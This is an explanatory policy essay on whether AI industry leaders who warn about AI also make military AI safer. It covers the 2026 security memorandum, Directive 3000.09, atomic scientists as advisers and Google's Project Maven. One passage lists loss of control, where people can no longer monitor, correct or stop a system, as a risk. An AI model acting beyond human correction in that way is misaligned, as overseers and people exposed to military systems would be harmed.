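# Technology leaders who warn about AI and also arm the military: does their involvement reduce the risk?

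## The leaders, their roles, and what counts as lower military risk

Several people best known for warning about the dangers of artificial intelligence also help armed forces use it, as advisers, donors, investors or suppliers. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, has been all four. On the American television programme *This Week*, he warned of "computers running on their own, deciding what they want to do", and said someone should be ready to unplug them. Within days of that appearance, on another programme, he described the future of war as networked drones under AI control, with people well behind them but keeping "meaningful" control. By then he had started a drone company, White Stork, which had supplied Ukraine. In *Eric Schmidt Says AI Is Becoming Dangerously Powerful*, a Gizmodo reporter interpreted his warnings as part of a sales pitch.

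Does these leaders' involvement make military use of AI less dangerous than it would be without them, or does it mainly make that use more acceptable and perhaps bring it sooner?

To judge whether Schmidt's involvement reduced the risk, we need to find out what changed because of it. His motives do not settle the question, because someone with a stake in a drone maker can still give sound advice about drones, and generals can follow bad advice from someone with no stake.

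### Five leaders and four channels

Four other people fit the description well enough to be included with Schmidt. Two public documents help show what they fear. A 2015 open letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. A one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

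| Leader | Stated worry | Military role |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | AI systems that improve themselves and act on their own | Chaired two US advisory bodies on defence technology and AI; started a drone maker |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | Has called AI a risk to civilisation; signed the 2015 letter | Sells xAI's Grok model to the Pentagon; launches military satellites |
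| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Signed the 2023 statement | Sells OpenAI's models to the Pentagon |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Signed both documents | Leads the laboratory behind Gemini, which Google sells to the Pentagon |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Signed the 2023 statement | Held a $200 million Pentagon contract until a dispute over limits in 2026 |

The leaders do not all have the same power. Altman and Amodei run companies and can refuse a sale. Hassabis runs a laboratory inside Google, a much larger firm, and it is far from clear whether he could stop a contract that the rest of the company wanted. Schmidt was an adviser and could withhold only his advice.

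People in this position can influence armed forces through several channels. The most visible are official advisory bodies, such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired and which reported to Congress and the president in 2021. Advisers don't make rules, but they can change what officials regard as urgent. Philanthropy and think tanks work more slowly, by paying people who will later write policy. For example, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz supplied most of the money for the grant that started Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. Investing in or building companies gives a leader a say in the design of weapons, as at White Stork, where somebody has to decide how much a drone does on its own.

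The last channel is contract terms. A company that sells access to a model can write limits into the deal, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. President Trump narrowed this channel on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies must now make sure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, describes the ban on switching models off alongside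 Anthropic's limits. A supplier can still negotiate before it signs, but on a strict reading, even training a model to refuse certain tasks might count as preventing its use.

### The kinds of military AI

Much military AI is office software. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform where Pentagon staff can use commercial models for research, documents and image analysis. A newer pilot programme will use AI to manage the classification of sensitive information (Lawrence, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). Logistics tools that forecast demand for fuel or spare parts also fit this category. A mistake can expose a secret or leave a unit short of parts, and people may eventually be harmed as a result, but the software is several steps away from any use of force.

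Decision-support systems are much closer. They combine sensor data and suggest targets, priorities or plans to a person who makes the formal decision. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a formal programme of record in March 2026. Ukraine's counterpart, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. It now handles live video, friend-or-foe identification and drone traffic over the front.

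An autonomous weapon goes further because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without any more human action. Governments have no agreed international definition of the term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so claims about who has such weapons need some care. The CSIS paper, for example, states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but some pages later it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The paper is clearer about why armies want more autonomy. A strike with one small piloted drone in Ukraine takes a crew of three to six people, and jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone.

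Another kind of military AI is software for cyber operations, which finds and exploits weaknesses in an opponent's networks, sometimes with no ordinary weapon or visible front line.

The boundaries between these settings matter more legally than technically. A general-purpose language model that a company sells for office work can also run inside targeting software, as xAI's Grok did inside Maven during the 2026 war with Iran. A supplier that wants to influence how the military uses its product therefore has to know which setting it is selling into.

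### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) updates that policy. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not specify a level. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. A person does not have to approve each shot, because human judgment can come earlier, when a commander decides where, when and against what to activate a weapon.

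Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends largely on who picks the target. If an operator selects an individual target or a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, and the weapon then homes in by itself, it is semi-autonomous. "Any tank of this model" is too broad to count as a specific group. A weapon that selects its own targets after activation is autonomous, even if a supervisor can interrupt it.

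Both kinds need realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. They must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or get further input from an operator. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The exemptions from this senior review include supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles, and weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

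The directive is a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to the waivers and the ambiguity left in key terms.

The exclusions may matter more for the companies in the table. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. A CSIS paper argues that the directive's definition of autonomy, which depends on what a system does, could in principle cover software that chooses targets and directs drones, but that in practice people still take it to mean the drone. The paper recommends that the definition name the software. Until it does, a language model inside a decision-support system where an officer clicks "approve" may escape the senior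 review altogether. Much of what Altman, Musk and Amodei sell is likely to be used in such systems.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum also ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. It refers to the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but does not specify which safeguards to keep. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask about the risks of a hurried rewrite. DefenseScoop (2026) quoted his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) was still arguing in late July for a limited update to the definitions.

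The Senate Armed Services Committee added detail to the phrase about human judgment in its June draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require systems to have a means of intervention and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also forbid leaving a nuclear launch decision to AI. The same senators urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the testing office that would check the new requirements faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The rules were still undecided in the autumn, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong limits in the bill.

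The directive gives a baseline for judging the leaders. An executive who announces that the Pentagon has promised "human judgment" over weapons has obtained only what Pentagon policy has required since 2012. A term counts as influence only if it requires more than the policy does or would stay in force if the policy changed.

### What "military risk" could mean

The Pentagon uses "risk" in a fairly narrow sense. The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit, including unacceptable collateral damage. It defines minimising failure as reducing such events to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as reaching the lowest possible risk, which an army could do by never firing.

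People who argue about technology leaders and the military usually have more than this in mind. At least five risks are in play:

- Civilian harm covers death, injury and destruction among people who are not lawful targets. It includes harm from strikes that went exactly as planned.
- Accidents include friendly fire, malfunctions and cases where an enemy deceives the system. The victims are often a country's own troops.
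- Escalation between states means that AI makes a crisis more likely to become a war, or a war more likely to become nuclear, for instance because each side leaves itself less time to think.
- Misuse against a country's own citizens is mostly a matter of surveillance. Trump's memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which leaves open how much the law already allows.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

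A measure can lower one of these risks and raise another. For example, making a drone break off its attack when jamming cuts its link to the operator is safer for bystanders, but not for the soldiers who were counting on the strike. Similarly, a supplier's ability to switch off its model offers some protection against misuse by a government, but a system could then fail during a battle because a company in San Francisco switched off the model. Trump's memorandum addresses this danger.

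Better targeting is a harder case because it can either reduce or increase civilian harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air force carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, or 40 in total. New software halves the average to 0.2 and lets staff prepare targets three times as fast. If commanders use all the extra capacity, they carry out 300 strikes and kill 60 civilians. The supplier can truthfully report that each strike is now twice as safe. Whether the war is safer for civilians depends on how many of the 200 extra strikes would have happened without the software, by cruder means.

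### Four possible effects, and how to tell them apart

Engagement with the military could have four effects. It could make use safer, meaning that at least one of the five risks falls and the others do not rise by more. It could make no difference, because somebody else would have done the same work on the same terms. It could increase acceptance among the public, staff or lawmakers without changing the systems. It could also speed up adoption. Several of these effects can happen at once. For example, a company might secure a real limit on one use, make ten others more acceptable through its good reputation, and bring all of them forward by a year.

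To show that a leader or company had made military use of AI safer, one would need a design feature or rule that the military did not already have, a record connecting it to that leader or company, and a sign that it held when it was inconvenient, such as an operation that officers changed because of it. A published principle is much weaker evidence. Incident data would help a great deal, and the Senate draft would create a repository for failures and near misses.

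The claim that a company's involvement makes no difference can be tested by what happens after it refuses a contract. If a rival signs within weeks and accepts the terms the first company rejected, the first company was replaceable and its refusal had little direct effect. A long delay, a weaker substitute, or a rival's contract that includes the disputed limit would each suggest that the refusal mattered.

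Wider acceptance is a matter of opinion, so surveys and experiments can measure it. Researchers could describe the same weapon to two groups and tell only one of them that a safety-minded company had helped to build it. If approval is higher in that group, the company's reputation explains the difference, since the weapon is identical. Staff protests that fade after a respected figure joins would be weaker evidence, because protests can also fade as people get used to what they objected to.

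The military's adoption of AI is clearly speeding up, but it is hard to attribute this to any one leader. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, some 240 times as much. Hegseth has since announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that its planners intend to have it working by 1 October 2027. When official demand grows like this, one more enthusiastic adviser may hardly speed up adoption, while a supplier with the only suitable model for a classified network may bring it forward by months. If a new system really does spare civilians, delaying it leads to more deaths, so faster adoption is not always harmful.

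All of this is harder to check than it should be. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon under the directive. Later laws require the defence secretary to report to Congress each year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify it of waivers. Outsiders mostly rely on contracts, court filings and what the companies choose to disclose, from which they can learn far more about what a supplier asked for than about how an operator later used the system.

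## Atomic scientists as advisers and critics, 1945–1972

The atomic scientists faced the same problem earlier, and their case is easier to check because governments have since released much of the record. Physicists who feared the atomic bomb built it, advised on its use and then argued over whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Some AI leaders encourage the comparison. Schmidt, for example, co-wrote a proposal to deter a race to superintelligence that is modeled on nuclear deterrence.

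### Two reports in June 1945

Fear of a German bomb had brought many scientists into the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before any bomb was ready. On 11 June seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory advised against a surprise attack on Japan. Their report, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), proposed first showing the weapon to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

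The Franck Report was mainly concerned with what would come after the war. It argued that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, because other countries already knew the basic physics, and that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. Only international control could prevent that race, and a country that had used such a weapon without warning would have trouble persuading others to trust it. If control was hopeless, the report advised the United States to put off both the attack and the demonstration, to lengthen its lead before the race began. It did not rule out eventually bombing Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved.

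Five days later, four physicists took the opposite position. They made up the scientific panel of the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use", because they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Their colleagues were Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The panel also advised telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking them how all the countries might cooperate.

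Neither report seems to have changed the decision to bomb. The Interim Committee had settled on an attack without warning by 1 June. When Franck brought his report to Washington, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who sat on the scientific panel, attached a note complaining that the Chicago group had ignored the lives an attack would save. Stimson may never have read the report, but documents in Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005) show that his assistant sent him a summary of its arguments on 26 June. By then the committee had reaffirmed its advice.

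The panel's advice on diplomacy had slightly more effect. The committee recommended that President Truman tell Stalin about the project at the Potsdam conference. Truman mentioned a new weapon of unusual force, but he didn't say that it was atomic or invite cooperation.

How much the panel could have changed depends on whether Truman seriously considered alternatives to using the bomb. The historian Barton Bernstein argues that Truman never questioned the assumption that he would use it, in which case dissent from the panel's four physicists might have achieved nothing. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he chose among real alternatives. If so, the panel mattered more, because it dismissed the one alternative that physicists were best placed to design. The timing supports Bernstein's view, since the panel reported two weeks after the committee had first decided.

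The Chicago group had more success afterwards. Its members formed the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Eugene Rabinowitch, the report's main drafter, edited until his death in 1973. The group had also guessed that other countries might need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested a bomb in August 1949.

### The hydrogen bomb

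That test set off a campaign for a "crash" programme to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic explosion to ignite a far larger one in hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers what to do. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort, even though it thought one had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.

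Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, "providing by example some limitations on the totality of war". Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted a mutual pledge with the Soviet Union, which they thought could work without inspectors because nobody could perfect such a bomb without testing it and other countries would probably detect the test. Both groups relied on America's atomic stockpile for retaliation. In the same report, they also called for more fissionable material and greater efforts to produce atomic weapons for the battlefield.

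Truman rejected the advice against developing the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes his decision as virtually inevitable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "intolerable" for Moscow alone to have the bomb, and Congress was pressing for its development. Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whose judgment Truman trusted, listened to Oppenheimer, then asked a colleague how setting an example could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm.

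Many opponents of the hydrogen bomb blamed secrecy for their defeat. Truman had barred government scientists from discussing the bomb in public, and Robert Bacher, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, implied that open debate might have changed the decision to develop it. Polls only partly support this view. About 73 per cent of Americans backed the decision and 18 per cent opposed it, although roughly half would have preferred to try for an agreement with Moscow first.

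The advisers had also weakened their own case. Most of them had supported work on the Super, at a slower pace, since 1947, and their report did not explain why they had changed their minds. Their technical arguments settled little. One member, Lee DuBridge, calculated that each hydrogen bomb would use enough material and reactor time for eight atomic bombs, but even by his figures it destroyed a given area at a third to a half of the cost. Their remaining argument was a moral judgment about a weapon for annihilating cities, which a president who did not share it could set aside.

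Herbert York, who had run the Livermore weapons laboratory, came to think the overruled advice was basically correct, as he says in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. But the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Moscow would never have considered an agreement (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005, *Hans in War and Peace*). His account counts heavily against the Fermi–Rabi pledge, but less against the majority's argument that America would be safe even if the Soviets went ahead.

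### Why Bethe joined

Hans Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during World War II. In February 1950 he told the laboratory's director that developing the hydrogen bomb was morally wrong and that he would not take part, though a war might change his mind. The Korean War began in June, and he started working on the bomb that summer.

Bethe gave several reasons over the years for working on the hydrogen bomb, and they are not entirely consistent. In 1954 he testified under oath that his main motive had been the hope of proving the bomb impossible (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). In the spring of 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked likely to work, and Bethe then concluded that the United States should have the weapon first. He stayed and led the theoretical work. Much later he added that somebody else would have done it anyway, and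 that by being around Los Alamos he might still be "a force for disarmament". *In Memoriam* (Garwin and von Hippel, 2005) quotes this remark and his next thought, that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

Teller thought it mattered that Bethe and others had stayed away at first. He complained that the coolness of Oppenheimer and of James Conant, the Harvard president who had led the opposition on the advisory committee, was hurting recruitment. Richard Feynman and Julian Schwinger, two of the best theorists in the country, were among those reluctant to come. Bethe testified that the programme had lost no time, because until 1951 there was no workable plan for extra people to work on. He was defending a friend, but calculations by Ulam and Fermi in 1950 had indeed shown that Teller's original design would probably fizzle out. The refusals therefore caused little delay,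 and Bethe's presence did not stop the bomb either.

He was more successful in his hope of becoming a force for disarmament. In 1957 he joined President Eisenhower's new Science Advisory Committee, and he used the position to get the government to study a ban on nuclear tests. Perhaps his work on the hydrogen bomb had kept him acceptable in Washington, though his standing from the war might have been enough.

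In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance despite his standing, after a hearing in which its lawyer used the 1949 advice against him. In an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he conceded that he had opposed the programme itself, not merely a crash effort. Los Alamos National Laboratory attributes the ruling to his left-wing associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, not to any mishandling of secrets. The government vacated the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. The process had broken the commission's own rules, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022). Advisers in the 1950s had already seen that an unwelcome opinion, once written down, could be used against them.

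### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam

The JASON group, founded in 1960, brought academic scientists together each summer to work on defence problems. In 1966 one of its members, Freeman Dyson, heard a senior military figure muse about using an occasional nuclear weapon in Vietnam to keep the other side guessing. Alarmed, he studied the idea with Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, and they finished *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* in March 1967.

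They argued almost entirely in military terms. The enemy moved in small groups under forest cover and offered few targets worth a nuclear weapon. Replacing the conventional bombing of North Vietnam would take about 3,000 such weapons a year. American troops were crowded into large bases and ports, which would be excellent targets if China or the Soviet Union supplied the other side with nuclear weapons.

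The study's argument was a shrewd one to make to the Pentagon, but historians have not tied any decision to it. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara already opposed nuclear use, and President Johnson feared a war with China, so at most the study gave arguments to people who had already made up their minds. It also did not end military interest in nuclear weapons. Early in 1968 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, had his staff plan for using them in case the base at Khe Sanh was about to fall, until Johnson stopped the planning.

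Another JASON project had a clearer effect, but not the one the group intended. In 1966 its members proposed a barrier of electronic sensors across North Vietnam's supply routes as an alternative to bombing the North. McNamara adopted the idea, but the Air Force used the sensors to find bombing targets in Laos, and the bombing of the North continued.

### Pugwash, the test ban and missile defence

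Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, was also among the 22 people who met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957 for the first of the Pugwash conferences between Western and Soviet scientists. The participants came as private individuals, but many advised their governments.

Scientists from both blocs also met officially. In Geneva in 1958, experts including Bethe, who was among the American advisers, agreed on a design for 180 monitoring stations that could detect underground tests above five kilotons. Teller and his colleagues then showed that a large cavity could muffle an explosion's shock by a factor of up to 70. Bethe checked the calculation and was unhappy to find it right in principle. A complete ban now seemed to need inspectors on the ground. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", to reduce that need, and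 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea that December. But he would accept only two or three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista draws on Soviet archives to make the strongest case that Pugwash mattered. Soviet delegates reported what they heard to the Communist Party's Central Committee, and some went on to press the arguments at home. Because the system was so centralised, a scientist who persuaded the leader could change policy quickly, but reaching him was hard and he could always refuse. In 1961 Sakharov objected to a new round of Soviet tests, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues for meddling in politics. A year later Sakharov passed a minister a colleague's suggestion to revive the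 idea of a test ban that exempted underground tests, and the minister was interested.

By then, Khrushchev had other reasons to listen. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, he was falling out with China, and protests against radioactive fallout had been growing since 1954, when an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A ban on open-air tests addressed the protests without limiting either military much. Garwin and Gottfried, who both worked with Bethe, concede that the ban did little to slow the arms race.

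Evangelista's evidence matters most for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each side to two missile-defence sites, because Soviet thinking visibly changed on this issue. American scientists argued at a Pugwash conference in 1964 that missile defences would speed up the arms race, since each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Most of their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still telling Johnson that defence was moral and attack was not. Over the next year or so, Soviet leaders became willing to negotiate limits on defences. Evangelista credits this change to Soviet scientists who had absorbed the American argument in Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group.

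There are other explanations. Soviet engineers could see without American help that Moscow's own missile defence was expensive and worked poorly. Richard Nixon maintained that his missile-defence programme had given Moscow a reason to bargain, whereas Garwin and von Hippel say that the collapse of support in Congress forced him to negotiate. Garwin has a stake in this account because he and Bethe wrote the best-known article against the system in 1968. But he and von Hippel also give much of the credit to suburban residents, who were alarmed that the Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. The residents' protests gained the physicists a hearing in Congress that they had not had before.

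### Access, interests and ownership

Technical advice had the most influence when it gave a leader a way to do something he already had reason to want. Khrushchev could offer the black boxes as a minor concession, and both governments had begun to doubt that missile defence was worth the money. Contacts between American and Soviet scientists also helped, because a Soviet leader was more willing to hear an American argument from a Soviet academician than from an American. In 1949 the advisers had neither advantage. They asked Truman to give up a weapon that his generals wanted, and they had no Soviet colleague who could tell them whether Moscow might do the same.

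The comparison with today's technology leaders fails in two ways. These scientists did not own the weapons makers, and neither Oppenheimer nor Oliver Buckley, who served with him on the 1949 committee, stood to make a fortune if Truman built the hydrogen bomb. Industry did have seats on the committee. Buckley ran Bell Laboratories, whose parent company took over management of the Sandia weapons laboratory the week the committee met, on terms that allowed it no profit. He signed the call to renounce the hydrogen bomb.

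The government owned the reactors, laboratories and weapon designs, so it did not depend on firms that the scientists controlled. Truman could overrule Conant, and the Atomic Energy Commission could revoke Oppenheimer's clearance. The government did need scarce people, as Los Alamos found when recruiting in 1950, and they could individually refuse to work, as Bethe urged scientists everywhere to do in 1995 when he called for an end to work on nuclear weapons. The Pentagon, by contrast, buys its most capable AI models from companies that earn money from selling them but can refuse to.

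## Pledges against autonomous weapons and Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, 2015–2019

Google gave up its Pentagon contract for Project Maven in 2018 after a staff revolt. Other companies continued the work, which makes the episode the best early test of whether one company's refusal changes what the military gets. Leaders of the AI industry had been signing statements against autonomous weapons since 2015. The first two statements asked governments to act but did not restrict what the signers could sell.

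### Two letters and a pledge

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, released its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signers feared an arms race in weapons so cheap to mass-produce that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, but the letter doesn't define "meaningful". The ban would not cover defensive systems, nor would it cover cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones if people make all the targeting decisions. The signers also accepted that AI could make battlefields safer for civilians.

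The signers promised nothing about their own conduct. The closest passage is a remark that most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons, just as most chemists have none in building chemical ones. A copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that campaigns for a ban, shows 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. Its short list of notable signers includes Musk and Hassabis but not Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg.

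Two years later 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Musk, Hassabis and Suleyman, signed an open letter to the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Killer robots* (2017), presented the letter as a call for a ban, but the letter, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), does not contain the word "ban". The founders implored governments "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers", which a government could claim to have done with a code of conduct. They also offered their engineers as technical advisers. Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than its publicity.

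The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), by contrast, committed its signers as well as calling for laws. Because no such laws existed, they promised neither to take part in nor to "support" developing, making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch in Stockholm on 18 July. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Musk and Hassabis signed as individuals (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* also names Suleyman and Legg.

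| Statement | Asked of governments | Promised by signers | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015 | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Nothing | Musk, Hassabis |
| Founders' letter, 2017 | Protection from the dangers of such weapons | Nothing, beyond an offer of technical advice | Musk, Hassabis, Suleyman |
| Pledge, 2018 | Strong international norms and laws | To take no part in lethal autonomous weapons and give them no support | Musk, Hassabis, Suleyman, Google DeepMind |

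The 2018 pledge covers only weapons that identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision, according to Conn's announcement. It excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. Software that suggests a target to an officer is also outside the definition, even if the officer has little time to think. On that reading, Musk can sell Grok for use in the Maven Smart System without breaking the pledge, as long as a person approves each strike.

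The word "support" is harder to define. A company that sells a general-purpose model to a department that is also developing autonomous weapons might be supporting those weapons, but the pledge created no body to decide whether it is. The pledge also requires no reporting and sets no penalty for violations. DeepMind's signature did not bind its owner, Google.

The letters may have had more effect on diplomacy. Toby Walsh, one of the organisers, credited the first with helping to start formal UN talks, which 123 states agreed to in December 2016. But he was not a neutral judge, and other campaigners had also been pressing for talks. By April 2018, 26 states supported some kind of ban, including China, which wanted to prohibit the use of such weapons but not their development. By the end of 2019 the talks had produced eleven guiding principles but no treaty.

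### Executives on the Defense Innovation Board

The Pentagon was also recruiting advisers from the same industry. In March 2016 Defense Secretary Ash Carter created the Defense Innovation Board to bring private-sector methods and technology into his department. DoD News' *Secretary Carter Names Additional Members of Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016) lists 15 current and prospective members, with Schmidt as chairman. They included Amazon's Jeff Bezos, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Instagram's chief operating officer, a Google vice-president, a retired admiral and an astrophysicist. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017) from January 2017 list ten voting members, and Bezos is not among them.

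The Board could only advise, but it had ties to Project Maven, which would soon divide Google. Its members had an "advisory role" in the project, and some of their teams belonged to its steering group, according to minutes cited in Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. People from the industry were therefore helping to shape a programme that their own companies hoped to supply, though this isn't evidence that anyone steered the contract to Google, which had to compete for it.

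### What Google built for Maven

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work launched Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team was to start with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. Drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch. Work wanted software that would detect and classify objects and alert an analyst, and he wanted the team to add it to existing systems in 90-day sprints.

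Maven used ordinary machine learning. People hand-labelled objects in still images, about 150,000 of them by the end of the year, and a neural network trained on those examples until it could mark similar objects in new footage. Maven began with 38 classes of object. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* quotes him as saying that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". He also thought the Pentagon could build such a system only with commercial partners.

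Google became one of them in September 2017, after what one of its sales executives called a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights". The phrase comes from emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Google worked through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, under terms that barred either company from issuing a press release without the other's consent.

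Google told Conger and Cameron that it supplied tools from TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified footage. The software flagged images for a person to review, and a spokesperson said it was "for non-offensive uses only". But Google's engineers also worked on the product's user interface. In October 2017 a team visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who were due to start testing the product in June 2018. According to an internal timeline, the engineers were considering "more challenging use-cases".

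In the leaked emails, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, reminded colleagues of Musk's comment that AI might cause a third world war. She worried that the press would accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons. Her colleagues discussed when to disclose the contract and how to present it. Public warnings about AI had made the work more embarrassing, but Google still took the contract and kept quiet about it until Conger and Cameron broke the story in March 2018.

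### The staff revolt

Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million. The emails put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and mention spending of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took the larger figure as Google's expected revenue, but the wording fits the Pentagon's budget for all of Maven at least as well, and that budget reached $250 million in fiscal year 2021.

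Nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract, and about a dozen resigned, according to Gizmodo (2018). In their letter, which IT-Online (2018) printed, they asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Greene had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. They replied that the software could easily assist with both once the military had it.

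The employees also answered the argument that somebody else would do the work anyway. They wrote that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation made the contract no less risky for Google, whose business depended on the trust of billions of users, and that a company could not outsource moral responsibility for its technology. Neither reason depends on Maven stopping, so the protest could achieve its aim of keeping Google out of warfare even if the Pentagon replaced the company the next day.

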